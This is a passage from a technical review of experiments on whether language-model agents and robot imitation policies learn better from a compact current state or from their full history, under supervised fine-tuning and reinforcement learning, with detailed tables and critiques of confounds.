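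The Markov model, which drops the history, finishes ahead of the state-action-sequence model in all six cases, even though it starts behind on both measures in five of them. The most striking example is Sokoban with Qwen2.5-3B, where the Markov model starts with the lowest success rate of the three, 0.2%, and finishes at 89.7%. The action-sequence model starts at 0.5%, with more than twice as many puzzles solved at least once, but finishes at 1.0%.

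So better initial model coverage cannot explain why dropping the history helped RL in these cases. The Markov models must have learned more from the solutions they found, or found new ones faster during training. Data coverage could still be involved, because the density ratios in Propositions 1 and 2 compare the learner with the target throughout training, but Yuan and Xie did not measure those ratios for the language models.

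Another possible cause is that GRPO attempts each puzzle several times, so merging histories that lead to the same board averages out some of the noise in its rewards. Suppose eight attempts at a Sudoku with six empty cells each fill three cells correctly in a random order. Of the 28 pairs of attempts, an average of 1.4 will have the same board after three moves, but only 0.23 will also have the same history. A Markov model therefore receives identical inputs about six times as often as a model that sees the history. If every SFT demonstration comes from a different puzzle, identical boards will be rare. Dropping the history would then help RL more than SFT for a reason only loosely connected with exploration.

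### An exact score for every move

Yuan and Xie also ran RL without delayed rewards. They replaced GRPO's estimated advantage with A\*, the true advantage under optimal play, which a program can calculate for these puzzles. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, a move that keeps the puzzle solvable scores 0 and any other move scores −1. In Sokoban, the score depends on how the move changes the length of the shortest solution. These runs started from the original models, without the SFT warm-up.

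On Futoshiki, the action-sequence version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.1% under ordinary RL, 57.9% under SFT alone, and 54.8% with exact scores and no demonstrations. The model could therefore learn the puzzle despite the long list of moves. Under ordinary RL it lacked useful feedback, either because it almost never found a solution or because a single reward at the end did not show which moves were good. Exact scores fix both problems, so we can't tell from this result which one held the model back.

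The Markov model still did better than the action-sequence model in all six cases, by 7 to 94 points. Yuan and Xie attribute this remaining gap to generalisation. They argue that exact scores largely remove the difficulty of assigning credit and that using the same sampling temperature for every model controls exploration. An action-sequence model still has to learn which histories are equivalent, and may make mistakes on an order of moves it has not seen.

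That explanation is plausible, but giving the models the same temperature doesn't ensure that they train on the same boards. Each model trains on the boards it reaches, and models with the same temperature can still make different moves and reach different boards. The exact scores make every attempt informative, but they don't remove this difference. The density ratio can therefore still differ between formats.

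The comparison between Markov and action-sequence models also mixes the benefit of seeing the board with that of dropping the history. We can separate them again with the state-action-sequence scores from the same experiment. Sokoban has to be left out of a comparison with the earlier runs, because here its puzzles needed only two to four moves. For the other two puzzles, the gains from dropping the history were:

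| Model and puzzle | Ordinary RL | RL with exact scores | SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 6.0 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 30.6 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 3.0 | −1.4 | −10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 12.4 | 2.3 | −13.7 |
| Mean | 13.0 | 4.5 | −2.7 |
| Mean on harder puzzles | 8.7 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

On puzzles as hard as those used in training, exact scores remove about two thirds of the gain from dropping the history. This suggests that much of the gain came from coping better with a sparse, delayed reward. SFT gives feedback on every move, which could therefore explain a good part of its smaller gain.

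The gain doesn't shrink on the harder puzzles. A model filling ten blanks has to work from histories longer than any in training, while the boards near the end of the puzzle look much like the training boards. That favours Yuan and Xie's point about generalisation. But an SFT model has to work from the same longer histories and gains almost nothing on average from dropping them, so generalisation alone doesn't explain why RL and SFT differ.

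On the short Sokoban puzzles, the Markov version of Qwen2.5-3B solved 94.2% of attempts, while both versions with a history solved 0.2%. If we include Sokoban, the average gain from dropping the history in the exact-score runs is 20.9 points, slightly more than under ordinary RL, but this one result accounts for three quarters of it. The state-action-sequence model had the current board and an exact score for every move in puzzles of two to four steps, so its near-total failure looks more like a run in which the model never started to learn than a fair measure of how much the history hurts performance. A second seed would help to settle this.

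### Removing the board or the history after training

Yuan and Xie also tested what information a trained state-action-sequence model uses by changing the prompt for the Qwen3-4B versions at test time, without further training.

| Prompt at test time | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 89.1 | 58.2 | 44.2 |
| History without the current board | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Current board without the history | 39.2 | 3.1 | 26.6 |

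They conclude that the models rely mainly on the current board and comparatively little on the history. The Futoshiki result fits this fairly well, since the model keeps 60% of its score without the history. The Sokoban result doesn't fit, because removing the history lowers the score by 55.1 points, almost as much as removing the board does.

The test without the current board is also harsher than it looks. Taken literally, it gives the model no board at the first move, when there is no history yet, and a wrong first entry makes a Sudoku unsolvable. At later moves, the prompt still contains the previous board and the move made on it, so the model could work out the current board by applying that move. The collapse shows that it did not do this, perhaps because it had never had to.

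Both altered prompts differ from everything the model saw in training, which may account for much of the damage. Models trained on the current board alone scored 97.1%, 76.1% and 75.0%, so the history is not necessary for good play, but a model that has always had it can come to depend on it. In contrast, *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed in which language models play chess, compared prompts with and without the move history and found that most measures changed by only 1% to 5%. None of those models had trained on one fixed prompt format for the test.

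For the same reason, removing the history from an existing agent does not reliably show how the agent would perform if it were trained without it. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* instead keeps the agent unchanged and searches for a rule that updates a compact state after each step to suit that agent.

### Unequal numbers of demonstrations

The comparison between RL and SFT has a serious confound. The models that went on to RL had seen far fewer demonstrations than the models trained with SFT alone:

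| Model | Puzzle | SFT examples before RL | Examples for SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Sudoku | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | Futoshiki | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Sudoku | 7,000 | 18,000, used twice |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Sokoban | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Futoshiki | 10,000 | 32,000 |

With enough demonstrations, a model can learn to ignore old moves, so more data could shrink the gain from dropping the history even if the SFT objective had no effect. On Futoshiki, action-sequence models reached 57.9% under SFT and 0.1% under RL. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that imitation can succeed where exploration fails, but the SFT model had six times as many solutions to learn from.

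The scores after the warm-up offer a partial check, because they come from SFT on the smaller sets. Dropping the history lowers the score in five of the six cases, though often by less than a point because several scores are close to zero. The exception is Qwen3-4B on Sudoku, where dropping the history adds 25.6 points after 4,000 examples and 12.0 after 18,000. Dropping the history therefore doesn't consistently help SFT on smaller datasets, which favours Yuan and Xie's account. However, the large benefit on Sudoku falls by about half as the number of examples grows.

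Their experiment on warm-up length addresses the confound more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with SFT on 18,000 Sudoku examples and saved checkpoints after 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the steps. At 256 examples per step, the first two checkpoints came after about 3,800 and 7,700 examples. They then started a new RL run from each checkpoint.

When RL started from the 21% checkpoint, all three formats stayed at zero reward. From 43%, the Markov and state-action-sequence models began to improve, while the action-sequence model stayed at zero. Even when RL started from the end of the full SFT run, the action-sequence model never matched the final reward that the Markov model reached from 43%. So every format needed some initial competence before RL could improve it, and the formats that include the board needed less.

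Starting from the 43% checkpoint, the Markov model learned faster than the state-action-sequence model and finished slightly higher. As the warm-up grew longer, the state-action-sequence model caught up. Yuan and Xie interpret this as the model gradually learning the Markov structure of the puzzle. If they are right, enough SFT makes dropping the history unnecessary even when RL follows. The contrast in their main results might then partly reflect a difference in the number of demonstrations. The evidence is thin, since this experiment covers only one model and one puzzle, where dropping the history had added only 3.0 points.

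No experiment in the paper varies data coverage by itself. The warm-up experiment comes closest, but more SFT at once makes solutions more likely, helps the model learn the rules and gives it more practice with the prompt format. A direct test would hold the number of demonstrations fixed and change how many different boards or orders of play they contain. Yuan and Xie do not describe how their demonstrations order the moves, although this determines how much merging histories can help. If the demonstrator fills the blanks of each puzzle in one fixed order, every board in the data has exactly one history.

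Prompt length is another uncontrolled difference. Before the sixth Sudoku move, a state-action-sequence prompt contains six full boards, or 486 cells, while the Markov prompt contains one board of 81 cells. A small model may find the current board more easily in the shorter prompt. Yuan and Xie suggest something similar when they call the extra context redundant and a possible source of spurious correlations. Padding the Markov prompt with irrelevant boards would separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of treating different histories as different situations. It isn't obvious why length should matter more under RL, but occasional misreadings would do more harm when the model also has to learn from a single reward at the end.

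### Comparisons in chess and household tasks

The closest independent experiments compare board states with move lists in chess. None repeats the puzzle design, and each changes something besides the format.

Junkin and Nathanson (2025) used only supervised training in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*. A model trained on lists of moves chose the best move, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish, 40% of the time. Two models trained on board positions did so about 58% and 60% of the time. This gap of roughly 20 points is close to the Markov models' average lead of 23 points under SFT in the puzzles. Junkin and Nathanson give the same explanation for it, which is that a model given only moves must first work out where the pieces are.

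Their comparison is less controlled than the puzzle experiment. The model that reached 58% was a pretrained Llama, while the other two were trained from scratch. The best board model could attend to its input in both directions, but the move-list model could attend only to earlier input. The board models also learned from positions labelled with Stockfish's best move, whereas the move-list model learned from complete games between Stockfish and weaker engines. Each result comes from one training run. No model was given both the board and the moves, so the experiment cannot show whether dropping the history had any effect of its own. In chess, dropping it loses a little useful information, because a player who sees only the board cannot tell when a move will cause a draw by repetition.

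In the closest chess experiment using RL, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on chess puzzles with GRPO (*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*). Performance was almost the same whether the prompt contained the current board, the move history or both. This seems at first to contradict the other puzzle results, in which including the board added 38 points on average.

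Several features of the experiment reduced the need for a board. Every prompt listed the legal moves, which depend on the current position, and the notation marked moves that give check or checkmate. Without the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing useful. They could also reason in writing, and another neural network scored each move by the estimated chance of winning afterward. Each training example was a single position from a dataset, so a model never had to find its own way through a whole puzzle to get a reward. If the coverage argument is right, a compact state should help little when exploration is reduced to one move, and Hwang and colleagues found little benefit.

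The formats may also have performed alike because the models could make little use of either the board or the history. None of the original models gave a single correct answer when asked for the position that results from a given board and one to five moves. After RL, accuracy on the chess puzzles levelled off at 25% to 30%.

The result in a household task was closer to the one in the puzzles. *RLiD* (2026) reports an experiment in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent searches rooms and moves objects. The basic prompt showed a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model only its last two steps. In the other version, a program added a summary of what the agent had found, including which containers it had already visited. After 40 rounds of RL, success was 79.9% with the summary and 52.2% without it, although the two evaluations listed the available actions in different orders. By the end of training,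 the gap had narrowed to eight of the 134 test games (97.8% against 91.8%).

Many failures without the summary were loops where the agent kept returning to the same three or four containers while others stayed closed. The summary helped by completing the state, since it supplied information that two steps of history did not contain. The experiment has no SFT counterpart, but it suggests that measuring a compact state's benefit at one point in training can mislead, because a large early advantage may mostly disappear by the end. In Yuan and Xie's training curves, by contrast, the Markov models learned faster and in nearly all cases also finished higher than the action-sequence models.

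## Agent and reasoning experiments on state information before and after reinforcement learning

A model working through a long mathematics problem has no board showing the current state, as it would in a puzzle, so it has to keep its whole history or write its own summary. Repeating Yuan and Xie's test of dropping the history in that setting takes at least four models, because the full history and a compact state must each be tested with SFT and with RL. Few experiments include all four, and those that do tend to change something else as well.

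### Reasoning in rounds

The closest match is *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to solve problems in rounds. In each round, the model sees only the problem and its own latest summary. It reasons for a while, then writes either a new summary or the final answer. The comparison models reason in one unbroken stretch and can see all their earlier reasoning.

Yan and colleagues first trained both kinds of model with SFT on the same worked solutions. For the summary models, they cut each solution into pieces of at most 6,000 tokens and had another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, summarise the progress after each piece. They then trained both kinds with GRPO on the same problems, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows the summary models' accuracy gains over the full-history models, in percentage points, on three mathematics tests and one science test, GPQA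 Diamond.

| Test | 1.5B model, after SFT | 1.5B model, after RL | 4B model, after SFT | 4B model, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.8 | 12.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.9 | 7.7 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 6.7 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

The gain from using summaries instead of the full history is larger after RL in all eight comparisons, which is consistent with the puzzle results. For the smaller model, average accuracy rose after RL from 41.7% to 47.3% with the full history and from 44.1% to 54.0% with summaries. The comparison also avoids a weakness of the puzzle experiments, because each RL model started from the SFT model it is compared with. But this means the RL models had more training in total. Without a third group that continued SFT for as long, we can't tell whether RL widened the gap or any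 further training would have.

The unequal limits on reasoning are a bigger problem. At test time, a full-history model could write 32,000 tokens, while a summary model could write up to ten rounds of 8,000. During RL, the limits were 30,720 tokens for the full-history model and five rounds of 10,240 for the summary model. On one set of competition problems, the smaller summary model averaged 43,000 tokens after RL, more than the full-history model was allowed to write.

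A second version of the RL training gives some idea of how much this matters. It multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that fell with each extra round. The smaller summary model then averaged 10,700 tokens, fewer than the full-history model's 14,500, and scored 50.6%. Its lead was 3.3 points, compared with 2.4 before RL. The larger summary model finished half a point behind its full-history counterpart. This version handicaps the summary models because the full-history models had no such penalty. The fair figure therefore probably lies between the results of the two versions. A cap of three rounds would have matched the limits during RL almost exactly. Yan and colleagues did train with that cap, but compared it only with caps of five and ten rounds, finding that accuracy on the AIME problems rose more slowly and ended lower with three.

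### Can supervised learning find the best summary?

Training can make a model's summaries better or worse, whereas a Sudoku board stays the same. RL might therefore widen the gap by improving the summaries, even if it makes no better use of a compact input. Yan and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's summaries with ones written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had also written the summaries for SFT.

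| Summaries written by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, after SFT | 29.5 | 27.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after SFT | 32.4 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
| The model itself, after RL | 50.9 | 35.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after RL | 48.4 | 33.6 | 84.6 |

The outside summaries were better than the model's own after SFT but worse after RL. The differences are small (2.5 points on AIME 2024 is about 24 attempts out of 960), but they are in the same direction on all three tests. Even with outside summaries, the RL-trained model scored 48.4% on AIME 2024, well above the full-history model's 38.8%. Better summary writing therefore accounts for only about a fifth of its lead there, and a little under half on AIME 2025. The rest must come from other factors, such as better reasoning from a given summary, better timing or the larger token allowance.

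Yan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SFT should fall short. They define the best summary S as the one that minimises

I(S; R | Q) − β·I(S; A | Q).

Here Q is the problem, R is the reasoning so far, and A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. I(X; Y | Q) is the mutual information, which measures how much X reveals about Y for a given problem. The first term penalises a summary for keeping detail, the second rewards it for carrying information about A, and β sets the balance. SFT trains the model to copy summaries that an outside model wrote without knowing whether the final answer would be correct. A does not appear in the SFT loss, so they argue that SFT does not optimise this objective. They add that the summary most useful to the outside model may not be the most useful to the model being trained.

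The first argument shows only that SFT has a different objective. If the examples contain excellent summaries, a model that copies them well will still write excellent summaries. In the experiment, the model after SFT wrote worse summaries than the ones it had learned from, so part of its shortfall came from imperfect copying, which more or better SFT might have fixed.

The argument also depends on how the dataset was built. A developer could sample several summaries, let the model continue from each, and keep only those that led to a correct answer. SFT on these examples would use information about A through the way they were selected. Its gradient would match that of a simple RL method with rewards of 0 and 1, at least for the first update. The limitation is therefore specific to SFT on a fixed set of summaries chosen without regard to success. The claim that the two models need different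 summaries is more convincing, and the reversal in the table after RL supports it.

The definition of the best summary also has a flaw when a model answers a problem correctly every time. A is then always 1, so no summary can provide information about it, and the second term is zero. An empty summary makes the first term zero too, so it is optimal by this definition even if the model needed its notes to succeed. RL with a reward for correct answers avoids this problem because it rewards success directly, but that also means it doesn't optimise the stated objective.

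### Dropping the history without writing a summary

Delethink, a simpler method from *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), uses no summaries and gives both formats the same number of reasoning tokens during RL. After a model reasons for 8,000 tokens, Delethink deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and roughly the last 4,000. The model continues from there, for up to five chunks, or 24,000 tokens in total.

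They used 1,000 steps of GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Yan and colleagues used. The chunked and full-history versions started at about the same accuracy. After RL, the chunked version was ahead on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and level or slightly ahead on science questions and programming. This agrees with the puzzle results, but the advantage is modest when both versions are allowed the same amount of reasoning. A full-history model limited to 8,000 tokens finished 5.5 points behind the chunked one, so the amount of reasoning mattered considerably.

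There is no SFT arm, but the starting model offers a partial substitute, because DeepSeek had made it by SFT on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Aghajohari and colleagues ran three such models in chunks without any further training:

| Model | AIME 2024, full history | AIME 2024, chunks | AIME 2025, full history | AIME 2025, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 54.4 | 64.1 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
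| 14B | 68.9 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

These results go against the pattern. Dropping most of the history raised the 7B model's AIME 2024 score by almost ten points without any RL, although the three models' scores on science questions and programming changed by less than two points. Longer reasoning probably explains much of the gain. The full-history models stopped improving at around 32,000 tokens, but accuracy kept rising in much longer runs when the reasoning was split into chunks.

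When Aghajohari and colleagues ran the model trained by RL with its full history in 8,000-token chunks, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly four points, almost as much as it had gained from RL. The benefit disappeared with a longer context of 16,000 tokens, so they suggest that a short context makes the model behave as if it still had room to continue. If so, this gain has little to do with learning from a compact state.

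The coverage argument also doesn't fit Delethink well. Two attempts at a mathematics problem will almost never end a chunk with the same 4,000 tokens, so unlike showing only a Sudoku board, deleting the earlier text merges hardly any histories. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate instead that models may reason better in short contexts because most of their pretraining used short texts. That explanation would apply to SFT as much as to RL.

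Computing time is a clearer reason for short contexts to matter more under RL, which has to generate long attempts throughout training. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that RL with attempts averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100 processor if the model keeps the full history, and seven months if it works in chunks. In the same computing time, the chunked learner could therefore try far more solutions, even if it learned no more from each one.

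Deleting history also works only up to a limit, which the mathematics tests barely reach. Two larger models solved small crosswords about as well in chunks as with their full history, but they did worse in chunks on 14×14 crosswords, probably because the filled-in grid and the list of answers no longer fitted into the text carried forward. Smaller chunks had a similar effect during RL on mathematics. Chunks of 4,000 tokens worked nearly as well as chunks of 8,000, but a model with 2,000-token chunks started much lower and stayed behind throughout.

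### Predicting what the environment will do

An agent can also learn about the state without any change to its input. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained agents that type commands into a computer terminal and read the output. Ordinary SFT on such trajectories teaches the model to predict the expert's reasoning and commands. The terminal's output stays in the input, but the training loss ignores it. Their method, ActObs, includes it:

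loss = −[Σ_actions log p + λ·Σ_observations log p] / (number of action tokens + λ·number of observation tokens).

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token in the recorded trajectory. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary SFT, and ActObs uses λ = 1. The experiment tests whether learning how commands change the machine helps more once RL begins. It doesn't directly test the effect of removing the history, because both versions see the full history during training and at test time.

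Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on 50,000 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2. They then ran 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 other terminal tasks, rewarding only success and applying no loss to the terminal's output. They tested the models mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 harder terminal tasks, with 16 attempts at each. As before, Pass@k counts the tasks solved at least once in k attempts.

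| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary SFT | 4.5 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 16.9 |
| 4B, ActObs | 4.4 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 4B, ordinary SFT, then GRPO | 5.6 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 4B, ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 19.1 |
| 8B, ordinary SFT | 9.2 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| 8B, ActObs | 7.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B, ordinary SFT, then GRPO | 12.3 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
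| 8B, ActObs, then GRPO | 11.0 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

The 4B models scored similarly after SFT but differed after GRPO, at least for small numbers of attempts. At Pass@16, the ActObs model led by one task both before and after GRPO. The 8B results are more mixed. ActObs trailed by 1.3 points at Pass@1 after both SFT and GRPO. At Pass@16, it trailed by 2.2 points (two tasks) after SFT and led by 3.4 points (three tasks) after GRPO. The standard errors are about half a point at Pass@1 and 1.2 to 1.4 points at Pass@16, and they don't include variation between training runs.

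Results on a second benchmark, 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in training, give clearer support. The 4B models succeeded in 1.4% of attempts after ordinary SFT and 1.0% after ActObs. GRPO raised these rates to 9.7% and 13.9%, respectively. For the 8B models, the ActObs lead grew from 0.5 points before GRPO to 1.5 points after it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients during SFT, which determine how the weights change to reduce each part of the loss. At the start, the gradients for commands and for terminal output point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity falls to about zero, so learning to predict commands no longer improves the prediction of output. After ordinary SFT, the model predicts terminal output less well than it did before training, a decline that ActObs prevents.

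They attribute what follows during RL to exploration. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs model spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens, mainly late in a command, where it chooses file paths and settings. On one task, for example, a successful attempt started a virtual machine with 128 megabytes of memory, then 512, then 1,024, until it booted. The model that began with ordinary SFT never solved that task. Extra randomness alone doesn't explain the result, since raising that model's sampling temperature to match changed its scores by at most 0.7 points and solved no new task.

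This account partly resembles the coverage argument, because a model that keeps more alternatives open has more chances to find a success. But at 8B, the ActObs model solved fewer tasks in 16 attempts than the model it was compared with before GRPO, and more afterwards. As in the puzzles, measured success before RL did not predict which model would gain more from RL.

It's less certain that the cause is knowledge of what commands do. When Zhang and colleagues paired commands with outputs from other trajectories, the 8B model's Pass@1 after SFT fell from 7.9% to 3.7%, so misleading outputs do harm. When they substituted unrelated computer logs, Pass@1 stayed at 7.9%. They report no RL run from either model. An RL run from the model trained on unrelated logs would be especially useful because it could show whether the model has to predict the real consequences of its commands or any extra prediction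 task would help.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in one result, when they doubled the time limit on Terminal-Bench. The 8B ActObs model led at Pass@1 after SFT (10.1% to 7.9%) but trailed after GRPO (12.6% to 14.0%). With only four attempts per task, both gaps could be noise.

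## Robot and control experiments on coverage in imitation

Several groups have trained policies on expert demonstrations and measured how performance changes when the task gets longer or the policy sees more of its past. Their results seem to conflict. Policies did well on long tasks when they saw the current state and could represent the expert's behavior. Policies that had to work from a history of camera images often did no better than policies without memory, and one group attributes this to poor coverage.

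### Longer runs in simulated tasks

Foster, Block and Misra tested their horizon-free bound for SFT on two tasks that they could lengthen without making any single decision harder. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right. At each step, the policy receives 17 numbers that describe the figure and outputs six that control its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the policy takes the screen image as input and picks one of nine actions.

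In both tasks the expert was a network trained with RL. The researchers recorded runs in which it always took its preferred action, then trained a randomly initialized network on them. This network had the same design as the expert, which guarantees that it can represent the expert's policy. They repeated this for runs of 50 to 500 steps, scaling the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was 1 at every length.

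For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall in Walker2d was about the same at every run length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly as the runs got longer. The older step-by-step bound would have allowed the shortfall to grow tenfold. Foster, Block and Misra suspect that longer demonstrations helped in BeamRider because they contain more data, since 100 runs of 500 steps include ten times as many decisions as 100 runs of 50.

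Two other tasks gave less clear results. In a simple driving game, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, the shortfall rose slightly with length. In the only language task, a small GPT-2 transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall clearly grew with the number of symbols it had to write.

Foster, Block and Misra attribute this to the task getting harder. A network needs more capacity to handle longer strings, so the set of candidate policies in their bound must also grow. They measured that capacity roughly by multiplying the norms of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew much more with length in the bracket task than in the driving game. This fits their explanation but is indirect evidence, so horizon independence remains better supported for Atari than for text.

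The imitator received only the current observation in Walker2d and BeamRider, so these experiments don't show how well it would have performed with a long history as input.

### Robots that have to remember

Robots do much worse when the current view is not enough to choose the next action. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory. It had to search six drawers for a set of keys, move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows and then press a button, swap the mug in a coffee machine for another, and sort a stack of three coloured pieces before restacking them in their original order. The policies in the main comparison trained on 200 to 250 demonstrations per task, which people recorded by operating the robot remotely.

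The four policies used the same type of network and learned only by imitation. One received the current camera views. Another also received four or five past frames, spaced three to eight seconds apart. A third had the same history but also learned to predict the actions it had already taken (past-token prediction). The last used Big Picture Policies (BPP), Mark and colleagues' method, which adds a few key frames to the current view. Once a second, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about the wrist camera images, such as whether a drawer is open, and the policy keeps the first frame of each event.

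| Policy's input | Drawers | Marshmallows | Mugs | Stacking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Plain history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Key frames | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The figures for the first three tasks are success rates in percent. The stacking column gives partial credit for each piece the robot places correctly, because even the two best policies finished the whole puzzle only twice in 18 attempts. Without that column, the means are 17.0, 10.0, 25.0 and 52.8. The samples are small (the 33.3% in drawer search is six successes out of 18), but key frames beat plain history by 33 points in drawer search and by at least 35 in every other task.

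Key frames and the current view act much like a compact state, because they leave out most of what distinguishes one history from another. When Mark and colleagues replaced the plain history with them, imitation policies gained 41 points on average. In Yuan and Xie's puzzles, dropping the history under SFT added 1.4 points. A compact state can therefore help an imitator a great deal. Mark and colleagues did not train any policies with RL, so their results don't show whether it would help even more under RL.

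Part of the gain may come from information that the plain history lacked. In drawer search, that history covered the last 25 seconds, while a successful search could take up to 90 seconds. The key frames stayed in the input for the rest of the run.

### Why more history can make an imitator worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an earlier case of this problem, in which a driving policy sees both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the policy can predict the expert's braking very well from the light. When the policy drives on its own, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the policy brakes.

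To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the input in several tasks, including three Atari games. Imitators given this input needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the previous action made the imitator better at predicting held-out expert moves but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

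Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, attribute many such failures to imitators that repeat the expert's last action. They expect this when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the previous action can be inferred from the input. In one task, a version of Walker2d with part of the state hidden, the imitator received the last two observations. A simple predictor that saw only earlier actions predicted the imitator's next action with about a fifth of the error it had when predicting the expert's. The walker fell because its right knee kept repeating its previous action.

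A copycat policy can have a low average loss during training. Suppose the expert waits at a red light and then drives off, in a run with 99 repeated actions and one change. A policy that repeats the last action with probability 0.99 has an average loss of 0.056 per step, the same as if it gave each correct action a probability of about 95%. But it gives the whole run a probability of only 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.4%. The horizon-free bound accounts for imperfect training by adding roughly R times the excess loss over a complete run. That excess is 5.6 here, so the bound exceeds the largest possible reward and provides no useful guarantee.

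In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older policies, which output a single best action, repeated themselves more than the expert did. But diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, chose actions that depended on earlier ones far less than the expert's did, even with a long history in the input. Copying is therefore not the whole explanation for newer robots. Torne and colleagues introduced past-token prediction, which strengthens the dependence on earlier actions.

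They also found that history can help when the demonstrators are human. Three of their tasks are from robomimic, the benchmark in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Several people recorded the demonstrations and each did the tasks differently, so a policy needs the history to pick one approach and stick to it. Across six simulated tasks, diffusion policies with history and past-token prediction did over 30% better on average than those without history. Adding history without past-token prediction made the policies worse.

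In Mark and colleagues' tests, past-token prediction helped only when past actions revealed the state of the task. It helped with the mugs, but not in drawer search, where the robot pulls its arm back the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the keys.

### Is coverage the cause?

Mark and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and human operators mostly record runs without mistakes. Once the robot misses a grasp, its history is unlike any in the data. On the marshmallow task, the policy with plain history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

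They tested whether a better training signal could solve this. In simulation, the robot had to enter the password 1112134 on a keypad whose buttons changed places in every trial, so it needed to know how many digits it had entered. They trained the network to predict both this number and the next actions, using the true count from the simulator. The extra training made its predictions more accurate on new expert runs. But on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, little better than guessing among seven possible counts. The success score, the share of buttons pressed in the correct order, fell from 56% to 19%.

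The policy had evidently learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only while the expert was in control. This fits the coverage explanation, but the test didn't vary the amount or variety of data, so it mainly rules out one remedy.

Their experiment with more demonstrations is more direct. They had recorded 900 demonstrations for the mug task and used 200 in the main comparison. As they added more, the policy with plain history first got worse, perhaps because five operators with different habits had made the recordings. It then improved until it matched the key-frame policy. The plain history therefore contained enough information, but the policy needed more data to use it. In Yuan and Xie's Sudoku experiment, the model with the history also caught up with the Markov model as the SFT warm-up grew longer.

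In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of coverage on its own. They trained a key-frame policy with the exact time of each important event, and it still made mistakes. They then randomly shifted the key frames in the training data in time, without adding demonstrations. Moderate shifts raised the success rate considerably, but large ones lowered it again. Their explanation is that a narrow range of inputs makes the policy brittle, while a very wide range leaves too few examples of each case.

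They also built a toy navigation task in which the agent starts at 0 and has to be at either −1 or +1 at step L. It sees the correct destination only once, at a random step, and must remember it. The success rate of a policy with the full history fell as L grew, and it seemed to level off as the number of demonstrations increased.

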